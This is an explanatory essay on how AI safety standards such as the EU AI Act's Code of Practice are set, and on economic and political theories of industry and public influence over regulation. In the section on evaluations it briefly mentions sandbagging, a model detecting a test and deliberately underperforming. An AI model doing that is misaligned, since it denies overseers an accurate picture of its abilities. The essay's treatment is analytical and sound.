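# Public Concern and Industry Influence in Setting AI Safety Standards

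## What AI safety standards are and who writes them

AI safety standards are documents that set out how developers should build, measure or test AI systems to keep them from causing serious harm. Legislators usually write a duty in broad words, and then officials, committee members and company engineers work out what a developer has to do to meet it. Many people worry a little about AI, but few will ever read a standard, while a small number of companies stand to gain or lose a great deal from the wording of a test. Political scientists have argued for decades about who gets their way in such situations, and the answer can differ from one part of a rule to the next.

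European Union law defines a standard as a voluntary technical specification that a recognised standards body has adopted for repeated use. A harmonised standard is one that the European Commission, the EU's executive arm, has requested in support of a law. Under Article 40 of the EU AI Act, regulators presume that an AI system that conforms to a published harmonised standard also complies with the parts of the Act the standard covers. A company can still try to prove compliance another way, but it then has to persuade the regulator without that presumption. Most companies therefore have good reason to follow the standard, which makes writing one close to writing law.

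### From a legal duty to a pass mark

The closest thing in force to a law requiring AI companies to reduce serious risk is *Article 55* of the EU AI Act. It covers the most capable general-purpose models, the kind that can write software, answer medical questions and draft a contract. Their developers must test them and "assess and mitigate possible systemic risks", meaning large-scale harm to health, safety, rights or society. The Article does not list these risks or set an acceptable level for any of them. The detail is in the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers may rely on to show that they comply until a harmonised standard exists. When the Code came out, the duty covered models whose training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations, according to CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University.

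Setting a safety standard starts with deciding which harms it covers. The European Commission's Code names four that every developer must assess: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyber-attacks; and harmful manipulation of people's beliefs or behaviour. Developers must also look for other risks, for which the Code's examples include discrimination, loss of privacy and damage to public mental health, but the company itself judges whether its model poses a systemic risk of these kinds. A parent worried about teenagers and chatbots might well have made mental health compulsory too. No experiment could prove that parent wrong, because the list depends partly on a judgement about which harms people should fear most.

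The next step is to choose an evaluation, a test of what a model can do or how it behaves, used to judge whether it is safe enough. For biological weapons, a developer could give the model a set of exam questions, hire people to coax dangerous answers out of it (red-teaming), or run a human uplift study, which compares how well people do a task with and without the model's help. Exam questions are cheap, but knowing the answer to a question about a virus is not the same as being able to make one. An uplift study measures something closer to the actual harm, but costs far more. The European Commission's Code mentions all of these methods and lets the developer choose, provided that the method suits the risk and is at least "state of the art". The glossary defines that phrase as the forefront of research, going beyond best practice. It defines best practice as what the providers of these models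 accept as best, so the standard for judging companies depends partly on the companies' own views.

The same model can pass or fail the same test depending on the conditions. A public version may refuse to discuss pathogens while a version without safety training answers freely. A model may also do badly because the testers prompted it poorly, or because it detected the test and deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging. Under the Code, testers should have access, as appropriate, to the version with the fewest safeguards, and they must work at least as hard to draw out its abilities as a real attacker would. The European Commission's text gives 20 business days as a suitable minimum for most risks and methods. Testers will find less in five days than in twenty, but each extra day delays a company that is racing its rivals, so the decision about how long to test depends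 on how much undiscovered danger is considered acceptable.

A threshold is the measured level at which a rule starts to apply or a test counts as failed. Some older industries set numerical limits on risk. In the UK nuclear industry, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable, and one below one in a million is broadly acceptable. AI developers mostly use capability thresholds instead, which call for certain safeguards if a model can do a certain thing. A capability is only a stand-in for risk, since it leaves out how likely the harm is and how bad it would be.

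In Europe, each company sets its own thresholds. The European Commission's Code tells developers to define measurable tiers of capability for each of the four named risks, including at least one tier that the model has not reached, to add a safety margin, and to justify the result. CSET considered the timing a real safeguard, because a company that has to set its tiers in advance cannot quietly loosen them just before a release. The company can still revise them if it records how and why. Some companies have set no threshold at all. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a December 2025 review, examined one developer's policy that promised to measure accuracy on public biology tests but gave no score that would be cause for concern. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) found no authoritative, generally accepted set of thresholds anywhere, although governments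 had made one a goal at their 2024 Seoul summit.

A hypothetical case shows why engineers cannot settle this alone. Suppose an uplift study finds that novices complete a dangerous laboratory procedure 10% of the time unaided and 15% of the time with a model's help. The Code is concerned with models that "significantly" lower the barriers for attackers, so someone has to decide whether five percentage points is significant. A statistician can work out whether the gap is likely to be chance, but not whether society should accept it in exchange for a useful product. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) argues that the public should deliberate on the acceptable failure rate for high-risk AI, and that standards bodies should then translate the agreed figure into technical rules. It takes aviation's one-in-a-billion standard as its model, but concedes that many uses of AI have no accident record from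 which to derive such a figure. Even if the public agrees on a failure rate, engineers can change what it means by choosing an easy test.

An external audit is a check of a company's safety claims or practices by an outside organisation, which makes the company's account of its own results more credible. The European Commission's Code also requires testing of the model by independent evaluators, meaning those with no financial, operational or management dependence on the developer. A developer may skip this step if its model is no riskier than one that has already qualified as safe, or if it searched early for qualified evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, and could not appoint any. In the second case, it must treat the missing check as added uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable. A stricter definition of a qualified evaluator would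 leave fewer of them, making it easier for a company to report honestly that it found none.

The last decision is who sees the results. The full report goes to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the Act, without redactions unless national security law requires them. The public gets a summary without sensitive commercial information, and only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risk. CSET called this a significant limit on outside scrutiny. There is a decent argument for some secrecy, since nobody should publish a detailed account of how a model helped with a pathogen, but it also means outsiders cannot tell whether the company chose a demanding test.

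### The rule-writers

Legislatures write legal duties and decide when they start, and they can later revise those decisions. In July 2026, the European Union amended the AI Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) explain in *Regulating AI Agents* that the duties for "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in courts and schools, will now begin in December 2027 or August 2028, depending on the type of system.

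Agencies turn statutes into rules and guidance and then enforce them, but they do not always draft the text themselves. The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting of the European Code's safety chapter, according to the experts' own statement on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

Formal standards bodies write technical documents by consensus among the organisations that take part. ISO and IEC do this internationally, and CEN and CENELEC do it for Europe. CEPS's *With the AI Act, we need to mind the standards gap* (2023) describes CEN and CENELEC as private non-profits. Their joint committee is drafting the harmonised standards for high-risk AI systems, and its own presentation, the Council of the EU's *Standards in support of AI Act* (2025), lists businesses, researchers, consumers and NGOs among the participants. The JRC, the Commission's in-house research centre, warned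 in *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* that these standards might not be able to prescribe accuracy measures and thresholds for every high-risk system. They would mainly specify how a company must choose and justify its own. A decision about acceptable risk can thus pass from parliament to an agency, then to a committee, and finally back to the developer.

Government testing centres evaluate models and develop methods for doing so, usually without power to block a release. The American centre is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Formerly the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), it is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), because the federal government has adopted "super intelligence" as its term for AI (Terrill, *What AI's rebrand to 'super intelligence' means for the Pentagon*, 2026).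 NIST's official page for CAISSI lists tasks that range from testing models for cyber and biological dangers to guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary" foreign regulation of American technology. The centre works by voluntary agreement. In May 2026 NIST announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI for tests before release. The White House safety pact of September 2026 is also voluntary (TechSpot, *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers*, 2026).

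Industry bodies are associations in which companies agree on common practices, which regulators can then adopt. The Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, is the best known in AI safety.

### Diffuse and concentrated interests

Rules for petrol pumps can create a similar conflict. No pump measures perfectly, so a regulator has to allow some error. If a rule lets pumps deliver up to 0.5% less than the display shows, a driver who buys 50 litres a week at €1.60 a litre loses about €20 a year at most, and will never notice. A chain that sells a billion litres a year could gain €8 million. The drivers have a diffuse interest, which is a stake spread thinly over many people, while the chain has a concentrated interest, which is a large stake in few hands. When the regulator holds a meeting on how much error to allow, the chain therefore sends an engineer,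 while the drivers don't attend.

AI doesn't quite fit this pattern, since an engineered epidemic would harm people far more than losing €20 would. But the danger is uncertain, and one citizen who spends a weekend reading an appendix on test conditions will barely change it. The company that has to run the test has much more to gain from spending a weekend on the same appendix.

### Four levels of influence

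Public concern can act on a rule at four levels:

1. Whether anyone takes the issue up. Angry drivers may get the regulator to look at petrol pumps in the first place.
2. The direction of the rule, for example towards more checking of pumps or less.
3. Its strictness, such as whether the permitted error is 0.5% or 0.1%, and how soon the limit applies.
4. Its technical detail, meaning how an inspector measures the error.

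The technical details of a standard can matter as much as the law and the limit they sit under. Petrol expands by roughly 0.1% for each degree Celsius, so changing the reference temperature for a litre by five degrees matters about as much as the whole 0.5% tolerance. Drivers could win the campaign, the law and the tighter limit, and the choice of reference temperature could still cancel what they gained.

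Influence at one level does not carry over to the next, partly because different people make the decisions. Members of parliament have to consider voters, while an engineer on a drafting committee has to consider other engineers and perhaps an employer. People are also less likely to have an opinion on narrower questions. Someone can want dangerous AI models tested without having a view on how many days the testers should get. Rules can also be strict at one level and lenient at another. CSET judged that the European Code's safety chapter goes far beyond current industry practice. The chapter's procedures are demanding, but it lets companies decide how much risk is acceptable. Similarly, postponing a law can weaken it for years without changing the duty it imposes. The question of whether the public or the industry "won" therefore has no clear answer.

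An industry engineer's presence on a standards committee does not prove regulatory capture, in which an industry steers regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Developers know things about their models that nobody else does. If a company's engineer points out that the answers to a proposed test have leaked into the training data, the committee should drop the test, even if that suits the company. Showing capture requires evidence that the rule moved towards what the industry wanted, that the change made the public worse off, and that the industry caused it. A regulator may instead have found the industry's argument correct, or have held the same view all along. Independent testers with no product to sell can often say whether a technical objection was sound.

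AI developers can influence a standard even when they don't lead its drafting. Independent experts led the drafting of the European Code, but its definition of best practice still depends on what developers accept.

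## Theories of why industry prevails and when the public does

In the petrol example, the chain sends an engineer to the meeting and the drivers stay at home, however large their combined stake. *The Logic of Collective Action*, by the economist Mancur Olson (1965), gave the best-known explanation. Olson argued that people who share an interest won't necessarily act on it together. A campaign for a better rule benefits everyone the rule protects, including people who did nothing to help, so a self-interested person will leave the work to others. Economists call this free-riding. Earlier writers on pressure groups had mostly assumed that a shared interest was enough to make people act together.

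### One test, five firms and 100 million people

Suppose a regulator proposes a new safety test for AI models. The test would cost five firms $40 million each, or $200 million in total. The extra safety is worth $5 to each of 100 million people, or $500 million in total, so the test has a net benefit of $300 million. To contest the rule, either side would have to spend $1 million on engineers and lawyers to argue about it until it is final.

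A single firm that stands to save $40 million would pay for the $1 million campaign alone if it raised the firm's chance of blocking the test by more than 2.5 percentage points. No citizen would pay $1 million to gain $5. If all 100 million people chipped in, they would owe one cent each, but nobody has a selfish reason to send the cent. Even if $1 million guaranteed victory and each dollar raised the chance of winning by one in a million, a citizen who gave a dollar could expect to get back only $0.000005. A firm could expect $40, eight million times as much.

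Yet if we count everyone's gains on each side, a dollar of campaigning earns the public $500 and the five firms only $200. The public still doesn't spend that dollar, because the person who pays receives almost none of the return.

Organising makes things worse for the public, since asking 100 million people for a cent each costs far more than a cent per person. Most people won't even consider whether to pay, because finding out that the test exists and what it measures takes more than $5 worth of their time.

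Firms free-ride on one another too. In a harder fight, a second million dollars might add only one percentage point to their chance of winning. That point is worth $2 million to the five firms together but only $400,000 to each, so no firm would spend the million alone. If one large firm faced $120 million of the $200 million total cost, the point would be worth $1.2 million to it, and it would pay while its four rivals contributed nothing. Olson called this the "exploitation" of the great by the small. He expected small groups to do less than would be best for them but much more than large groups, because in a group of five, the other firms notice when one stops paying.

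### How large groups organise anyway

Some large groups do organise. Olson argued that they do so by forcing people to join or by offering a selective incentive, meaning a benefit that only members get. American doctors joined the American Medical Association partly for its journal and its help with malpractice suits. Their dues also paid for lobbying, which Olson regarded as a by-product.

His most telling case is the American Farm Bureau Federation. Farmers who joined a local bureau got priority access to a government-funded adviser, and the Federation had 466,000 members by 1921. Then officials restricted how much the advisers could do for the bureaus. By 1933 membership had fallen to 163,000, although the Federation was winning more legislation for farmers than before. Farm incomes also slumped in those years, which must have made the dues harder to pay, but the episode still counts against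 the view that people join lobbies because the lobbies succeed.

Consumer Reports works on a similar principle, selling product ratings and also campaigning on product safety. A group that campaigns on AI testing has less to sell, since a safer model protects people who never joined as much as it protects members.

A rich patron can avoid the problem by paying for the whole campaign. In the example, the public gains $500 for every dollar spent, so a foundation should pay if it values a dollar of other people's gains at more than a fifth of a cent. The political scientist Jack Walker found in 1983 that most American citizen groups had started with outside money of this kind. Patrons therefore weaken the prediction that nobody will represent the public. But the public's representative then answers to a funder, who may care more about engineered pandemics when most people are more concerned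 about their children's use of chatbots.

Olson admitted that his theory was of little use for charities, religious groups and people devoted to lost causes. He also noted that a member of a large group might rationally contribute if the expected benefit were practically infinite. Some people drawn to AI safety think the technology could kill everyone, so they see a large personal stake in it. But in the example, a citizen's dollar pays for itself only if that citizen's own stake exceeds $1 million. Someone who values their life at $10 million would have to believe that the test cut their personal risk of death by more than ten percentage points, and few people believe that of any single test. Campaigners who work on AI risk without pay are probably also motivated by concern for other people, which Olson's calculation doesn't include.

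Olson thought trade associations owed much of their strength to their small size. Of 421 in the American metal products industry, 153 had fewer than 20 members. Business as a whole is a large group and has the collective action problems that large groups usually have. Individual industries won tariffs and tax loopholes, but the business community failed to stop progressive taxation and the growth of welfare programmes. An industry should therefore be strongest on narrow questions that concern only itself, such as how to run a test.

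### Why a firm might want a strict rule

Olson explains who will take part, but not what they will ask for. In *The theory of economic regulation* (1971), Stigler argued that industries often want regulation. He wrote that, as a rule, the industry acquires it, and officials design and run it mainly for the industry's benefit. The five firms might therefore want a test rather than oppose one.

Stigler treated regulation as a product with buyers and sellers. The state can compel people to do things, which no firm can, so an industry has reason to buy some of that power. It offers political parties votes, campaign money and jobs. In return it usually gets protection from competitors rather than cash, because new firms would enter the industry to share a cash subsidy. American limits on oil imports cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, though Stigler reckoned that $2.5 billion in cash would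 have pleased the industry just as much. By the same logic, the five AI firms may come to like their $40 million test if it keeps out a sixth firm that has only $30 million.

Stigler argued that voters put up with this because they choose between parties, not individual rules. A politician who opposes favours for ten industries makes ten determined enemies. The people who would benefit would each gain only slightly, on ten subjects they have hardly thought about, and they don't vote as a bloc. Stigler called the channels of political decision "gross or filtered or noisy", which means weak preferences get lost even when most people hold them.

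As evidence, he compared the weight limits that American states set for lorries in the early 1930s. Limits were looser where farmers owned more lorries, where railways carried freight over longer distances and so competed less with road haulage, and where the roads were better. Together, these three factors explained about half of the variation between states in the limits for four-wheel lorries and a quarter for six-wheel ones. He acknowledged that his figures on occupational licensing were weaker.

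Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, “The Theory of Economic Regulation”*, point out that events soon cast doubt on the theory that industry obtains regulation for its own benefit. Within about a decade, the United States had deregulated airlines and road haulage, where rules had protected established firms, and Congress had passed environmental and consumer laws over industry's objections. The theory also doesn't explain why industry spends so much money trying to stop regulation.

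The public sometimes prevails partly because firms in an industry seldom all agree. Posner (1974), in *Theories of Economic Regulation*, complained that the idea of capture doesn't predict which firm an agency will favour when firms disagree, and that customers sometimes win as well. Suppose one of the five AI firms already runs the proposed test for its own purposes. The rule would cost that firm nothing and each of its rivals $40 million, so it may well spend its $1 million lobbying for the rule, giving the public support it didn't have to fund.

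The economist Bruce Yandle named this kind of alliance "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983. Baptists in the American South supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, liked the same laws because they closed their legal competitors for a day. Politicians could take money from the bootleggers while using the Baptists' arguments to justify the laws.

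Hewlett-Packard pushed for stricter environmental controls to raise its rivals' costs, according to *George Stigler 50 Years Later*, by Lancieri, Zingales and colleagues. Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022) recounts that safety rules for new drugs and the American banking reforms of 2010 imposed costs that large firms could bear more easily than small ones. These rules may still have been worth having, because a rule can make the public safer even if it also makes a large company richer.

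It can be hard to tell a bootlegger from a Baptist by their arguments. Noll and Owen observe in *What Makes Reform Happen* that people with money at stake in a regulatory decision typically argue in terms of fairness and the public good. A better method is to look for a provision on which the two would disagree. Both want liquor stores closed on Sunday, but only the Baptists want the police to raid illegal stills. In AI, the bootlegger might be a company that supports expensive tests for everyone but opposes outside access to its own results.

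### Why neither side gets everything

Stigler's former student Sam Peltzman, in *Toward a More General Theory of Regulation* (1976), explained regulation through the choices of a politician who wants support from both firms and the public. The politician favours either side further only while doing so gains more support than it loses. In Peltzman's main example, a regulator sets a price. If that price gives the industry its maximum profit, a tiny cut costs the industry almost nothing, because profit changes little near its peak, but it pleases buyers. A politician who needs any support from buyers will therefore make the cut, so the industry never gets quite the price it wants, even when it is much the stronger side.

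The same reasoning applies to the length of a safety test. Suppose each successive week of testing wins a politician 10, 8, 6, 4 and 2 points of support from the public, and loses 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 points from the firms. The politician will choose three weeks, since the fourth would win 4 points and lose 7. If public attention doubles all the gains, the politician will choose four weeks, and if it halves them, two. Public concern can affect a rule without any citizen attending a meeting, but only if voters will notice the difference between three weeks and four. If they notice only whether a test exists, the politician can satisfy them by requiring one and let the firms choose its length.

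The political scientist James Q. Wilson asked in *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) who a policy burdens, who it benefits, and whether each group is large or small.

| Who bears the cost | Who gets the benefit | Wilson's name | What tends to happen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Many people | Many people | Majoritarian politics | Popular opinion and political belief decide, as with state pensions |
| Many people | A few | Client politics | The few get their way quietly, as airlines did when regulation kept out new competitors |
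| A few | Many people | Entrepreneurial politics | Nothing, unless somebody rouses the public, as Ralph Nader did over car safety |
| A few | A few | Interest-group politics | Organised rivals fight it out, as employers and unions do over labour law |

The proposed AI test belongs in the third row, where Olson would expect the public to lose. Wilson thought the public could win with the help of a political entrepreneur, someone who builds a career or a cause on an interest that nobody has organised. The entrepreneur might be a senator, a campaigner or a journalist, and usually needs a scandal. Olson later accepted that politicians looking for votes could serve an unorganised group, since voting takes so little effort that people will do it for reasons that would never lead them to give money.

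A rule can move between rows of Wilson's table. A company that faces a costly test will say that its customers will pay for it in higher prices, or that the whole country will fall behind its rivals. If people believe this, the test moves into the first row, and the company no longer looks like a special interest defending its profits. A rule can also change rows as it gets more specific, since a paragraph about test conditions may interest only the companies that must follow it.

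An industry can also win without a rule. Kahn (1990), in *The Politics of Unregulation*, criticised economists for using the power of small groups to explain bad regulation while forgetting that small groups can also block good regulation. If the five firms block the test before anyone drafts it, they have won completely, but a researcher who studies only published rules will not count that victory.

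Industries often try to prevent regulation and then dominate it once it exists. In an essay for the collection by Lancieri and colleagues, Peltzman calls the failure to separate these two stages a significant limitation of the economic theories, including his own. He saw industry's influence at first hand in 1971, while working in the White House on a plan to let railways and lorry companies compete more freely. Gerald Ford, the Republican leader in the House of Representatives, told the staff to drop it because most congressional districts had hauliers and union members who would be furious. Four years later, with inflation rising and the government paying for a bankrupt railway, Ford was president and made the same reform a priority. It became law within about five years.

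Lobbying alone can't explain that reversal. Peltzman concludes that existing arrangements strongly resist change until they become too hard to defend. After a change, the industry goes back to shaping how the new system works. His account recalls only one case, and it is easier to say afterwards that an arrangement had become indefensible than to predict when it will.

### When people are paying attention

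The political scientist Pepper Culpepper gives a more general condition in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011): "business power goes down as political salience goes up." Salience is how much attention the public and politicians give an issue. In quiet politics, when salience is low, companies have the technical advice officials need, and ministers gain nothing by learning the subject themselves. When salience is high, companies still have money and lobbyists, but a minister who wants to win the next election may find it unwise to be seen helping them.

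*Quiet Politics and the power of business* (Morgan and Ibsen, 2021) reviewed a set of case studies and found that issues become salient because people make them so, although technical issues are less likely to become salient. In March 2014 only 13% of British adults named Europe among their top three concerns for the next election. Two years later Britain voted to leave the European Union, after a campaign in which politicians and newspapers did much to make people care about the issue. In Switzerland, executive pay became a public cause after the national airline collapsed in 2001 and people learned what its managers had earned. Campaigners forced a referendum, and in 2013 almost 68% of voters backed limits that business had opposed.

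Companies can also draw public attention to an issue. German banks wanted looser rules on how much capital they had to hold, a subject with no obvious popular appeal. They told small businesses that strict rules would make loans harder to get, and won the support of other firms and trade unions. The public attention helped them get the rules loosened. Culpepper's formula needs a qualification, because the outcome also depends on who raised the alarm and what they told people to fear.

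Politicians can also draw attention to one issue to keep another out of public debate. Morgan and Ibsen describe how Viktor Orbán's government in Hungary campaigned loudly on national identity while keeping quiet about its bargains with foreign manufacturers. A legislature could do something similar with AI by holding angry hearings about dangerous models and leaving the test conditions to a committee. The public would then pay close attention to AI but not to details such as the number of testing days. Any test of Culpepper's theory therefore depends on whether a researcher measures the salience of AI in general or of those details.

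Ten years after his book, Culpepper's *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* (2021) put more weight on divisions between companies and on the media. When the British government made clear that it would impose tough reforms after the financial crisis, large banks stopped defending their common interests and each worried about its own structure. Journalists matter because politicians respond to voters only if they think voters are watching. But the public can follow only a few subjects at once, and the media cover what they expect people to want to read, so test protocols are a low priority.

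### When the public has respectable friends

Gunnar Trumbull's *Strength in Numbers* (2012) disputes the starting point of this argument. It draws on cases from several countries, in areas such as consumer credit, medicines and farming, to argue that diffuse interests win quite often. Trumbull thinks scholars have worried too much about organisation, and that a group mainly needs legitimacy, a convincing claim that its aims serve the public. Activists, regulators and sometimes companies form what he calls legitimacy coalitions around such claims, such as that people need protection from harm or deserve wider access to a product. On his account, industry has had less power over American drug policy and European farm policy than most people suppose.

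Officials care whether they can defend a decision in public, a motive that Olson's model leaves out because its citizens consider only what they themselves stand to gain or lose. "This will save us $40 million" is a poor public defence, so a company that wants a weaker test has to give some other reason. That exposes it to argument from people who have no money to spend, such as an independent scientist, who can embarrass the company if its reason is bad.

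A coalition that includes companies looks like bootleggers and Baptists, however. Yandle and Trumbull could disagree about whether the campaigners were using the large firms or the firms were using them. The coalition's success in getting a law won't settle the matter, since both sides wanted the law. A later dispute in which the campaigners and the companies wanted different tests would be more informative. Trumbull's reading would look better if the final text followed the campaigners, and Yandle's would if the companies got their test.

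Trumbull's case histories show that weak interests can win, but not how often they do, since historians pick cases partly because something interesting happened in them.

### When there is too much to read

Even well-funded campaigners need to understand a rule to influence it. Wendy Wagner, an American law professor, argued in 2010 that companies can gain control of a regulation by supplying more technical material than others can absorb. She called this information capture. It can happen without bribes, secret meetings or promises of jobs, even when the agency is entirely honest.

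The American procedure of notice and comment makes this possible. An agency publishes a proposed rule, takes written comments and must consider them. If it ignores a significant point, a court may strike down the rule. Companies face no comparable penalty for making too many points. It is therefore safest for a company's lawyers to raise every objection they can think of, and for the agency to answer them all. If the five AI firms submit 10,000 pages between them, a charity with two specialists, each reading 100 pages a day, will need 50 working days just to read them. By then the comment period may well be over.

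Agency staff spend months discussing the questions firms raise, in the firms' own terms. They spend less time on problems that nobody wrote in about, including some that might matter more to the public. Much of the detail may also be settled before the proposal appears, because officials need technical facts to write a first draft and the companies have them.

Some of those 10,000 pages may contain sound objections, though, and their volume proves little about influence, since officials can read them and remain unconvinced. Measuring how comments change rules requires statistical analysis of the rules themselves. But Wagner identifies a weakness in Culpepper's remedy, which is that public attention can bring many more people into a consultation without adding anyone who can check the technical details.

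### What would count as proof of capture

The political scientist Daniel Carpenter argues that anyone alleging capture should do more than prove the harm and cause described earlier. They should also say what rule would have served the public, and show that the industry deliberately moved the actual rule away from it. The arguments above can make any rule that pleases an industry look like capture, but pleasing an industry is not enough to meet this standard.

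Stigler's study of lorry weight limits illustrates why a match between a rule and an industry's interests doesn't prove that the industry influenced the rule. Railways with long routes had less to fear from lorries, and states with longer routes allowed heavier lorries, which looks like the result of railway lobbying. But Carrigan and Coglianese report Carpenter's alternative explanation that thinly populated states need longer railway routes and also have fewer people for a heavy lorry to hit. Regulators might therefore have set the same limits without any influence from the railways.

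Whether a regulator should grant an industry request depends on how much the public would lose. In the AI test example, suppose the five firms ask the regulator to halve the length of the test, and the regulator agrees. The firms save $100 million. If the shorter test still provides $450 million of the original $500 million in safety benefits, society gains $50 million, and the regulator was right to agree. If it provides only $250 million, society loses $150 million. The lobbying, the meeting and the edited sentence could be identical in both cases, so an observer can tell them apart only by knowing how much danger the shorter test would miss.

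Even the bad version of the shorter test leaves the public better off than no test. Carpenter and the historian David Moss call this weak capture, and reserve strong capture for regulation so distorted that the public would do better without it. Repealing a weakly captured rule would make things worse, though people who discover industry influence sometimes conclude that the rule should go.

Carpenter's standard will miss some real cases of capture. Companies don't usually write down that they mean to harm the public, and experts may disagree about what a good rule would have been, particularly for AI, where few accidents have been documented. Failing to prove capture is therefore weak evidence that an industry had no improper influence.

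### Where the theories make different predictions

Olson would expect companies to attend every meeting and citizens to attend almost none, except through organisations with a patron or something to sell. Wagner would expect public-interest groups to drop out as the documents get longer. Culpepper and Wilson would expect public participation to surge after a scandal. If unpaid members of the public regularly sat through technical committees in ordinary years, that would be strong evidence against Olson's account.

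The direction of a rule should reveal more about companies' motives. If Stigler is right, regulation will mostly benefit established firms, often by keeping others out. Yandle would expect the firms that can meet strict rules most cheaply to support them and the rest to oppose them. A strict rule that every affected company fought and lost would count against both Stigler and Yandle, and in favour of Wilson's entrepreneurs or Culpepper's noisy politics. Peltzman would expect a compromise that is stricter when voters care more. His theory is harder to refute because nearly every rule is some kind of compromise, so a fair test has to check whether strictness rises and falls with public attention.

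Most of the theories predict that industry will have the advantage on technical detail. Olson gives the simplest reason, which is that the narrower the question, the fewer people have enough at stake to study it. Wagner would expect the advantage to grow with complexity, even on subjects that are in the news every day. On Peltzman's theory, a politician should give the public things it can see, such as a law and an impressive penalty, and concede measurement methods to the firms. Trumbull is more hopeful for the public, because a regulator who belongs to a legitimacy coalition may go on defending its purpose in committee. To distinguish between these theories, a researcher would have to follow individual clauses from one draft to the next and check which changes had a sound technical reason.

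The theories differ most about what happens once people lose interest. Culpepper would expect business to recover its influence as the issue gets less attention. Posner suggests that a legislature creates an agency while it cares about a problem, then takes on new problems and has less time to supervise the agency. The law may stay the same while guidance, exemptions and inspections become more lenient. Wilson's entrepreneur will have moved on to another cause, so the public's continued influence depends largely on whether he or she left behind an organisation with a budget. Yandle's bootleggers will keep defending a strict rule if they profit from it, even after the Baptists have lost interest.

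## Statistical studies of who changes government rules

The American notice-and-comment process leaves a good record for testing these theories, because agencies publish each rule both before and after people comment on it. Researchers can compare the two versions and check who asked for each change.

### How researchers measure influence

Suppose an agency proposes to give testers of AI models 20 days. Five AI firms ask for 10, a charity asks for 30, and the final rule gives them 15. A researcher would record a partial success for the firms and a failure for the charity. After recording hundreds of such requests, the researcher should be able to tell whether one side tends to do better.

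Some researchers grade each request by hand. Others use software to look for phrases that appear in both a comment and the final rule but not in the proposal, or use a language model to identify the position in each comment.

None of these methods can show that a comment caused a change. The agency's own engineers may have decided that 15 days was enough, in which case the firms only predicted the change. Firms with good lobbyists probably predict well, which makes them look more powerful than they are. The agency may also have wanted 15 days from the start and proposed 20 so that it could make a concession. Shapiro suggests in *When Will They Listen?* that agencies may "over-propose" in this way to look responsive.

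The comparison also misses any influence the firms had before the proposal came out. If they had already talked officials down from 60 days to 20, the researcher would see the last five days they gained but not the first 40. The data would also omit any test they had blocked altogether, which is the kind of victory Kahn had in mind.

Even deciding whether a rule has changed is difficult. Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, compared 954 proposed rules with their final versions, one duty at a time. Only 32% of the proposed duties survived in recognisable form, and most of the rest had no match in the final rule. Fan and Yao (2026), in *Who Gets Heeded?*, made a similar comparison for 29 rulemakings at the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and found that fewer than 2% of duties had disappeared.

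The two studies cover different agencies, but much of the gap between their results probably comes from how similar two sentences must be to count as the same duty. Leahey's software compares sentence structure, so a rewritten duty can look like a deleted one. Fan and Yao's software accepts looser matches, and it mistook some real changes for rewording. It classed 58 of 116 much-discussed duties as merely reworded, while human readers, who asked whether a company would have to behave differently, put only 15 in that class. Software of this kind could easily miss a change from 20 days to 15, because so little of the text is different.

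### Business, money and expertise

Most later work starts from *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006), which compared comments on American transport and labour rules with the changes that followed. It found that business comments predicted the changes better than other comments did. Some earlier studies had found little sign of a business advantage. The 2006 result fits Olson's and Stigler's theories, but it doesn't explain why business did better. Companies might have had more money or better lawyers, or they might have been right more often.

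Carpenter, Dagonel and colleagues (2024), in *Inequality in Agency Rulemaking*, tried to separate some of these explanations. They collected all 264,709 comments on rules seven agencies proposed under the Dodd-Frank Act, the 2010 US financial reform. They set aside comments from individuals and matched 5,869 organisations to records of their wealth. This let them compare rich banks with poorer banks, as well as businesses with charities.

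Participation was roughly what Olson would expect. About 12% of commercial banks commented on at least one rule, compared with 2% of credit unions, which are non-profit, and 0.2% of other non-profits. Wealth doesn't fully explain the difference. Among banks with about $1 billion in assets, the model's estimated chance of commenting was 29% for a commercial bank and 12% for a non-profit savings association. The non-profits that commented had average assets of $98 million, compared with $9 million for those that didn't.

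Carpenter and colleagues measured a comment's success by counting the words in phrases of ten or more words that appeared in both the comment and the final rule but not in the proposal. Wealthier companies scored higher, though the pattern was less clear among non-profits. Non-profits with more volunteers were no more successful, which counts against the idea that agencies listen to groups because they represent many people. However, the number of volunteers is a rough measure of membership, since a group can have a million paying members and hardly any volunteers.

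Expertise seems to explain much of wealthy commenters' advantage. Each legal citation in a comment was associated with about 14 more of the comment's words appearing in the final rule, and ten extra financial terms with about one more. Campaign donations and lobbying spending explained little. Carpenter and colleagues warn that this analysis requires strong assumptions. Comment length alone may also explain part of the pattern, because long comments contain more technical terms, citations and phrases that an agency might repeat.

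If influence depends on expertise, a small group with good lawyers should sometimes do well. One of the five highest-scoring comments came from Occupy the SEC, a consumer group. It pointed out that limits on banks' investments left a loophole for the banks' top employees, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, extended the rule to cover them. The highest-scoring comment, which a law firm wrote for the US Chamber of Commerce and others, included a marked-up copy of the proposal, and the SEC adopted several of the edits.

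Shared words can be misleading, though. Carpenter and colleagues counted words in both the final rule and the long preamble where the agency answers comments. An agency that repeats a bank's argument in order to reject it could therefore raise the bank's score.

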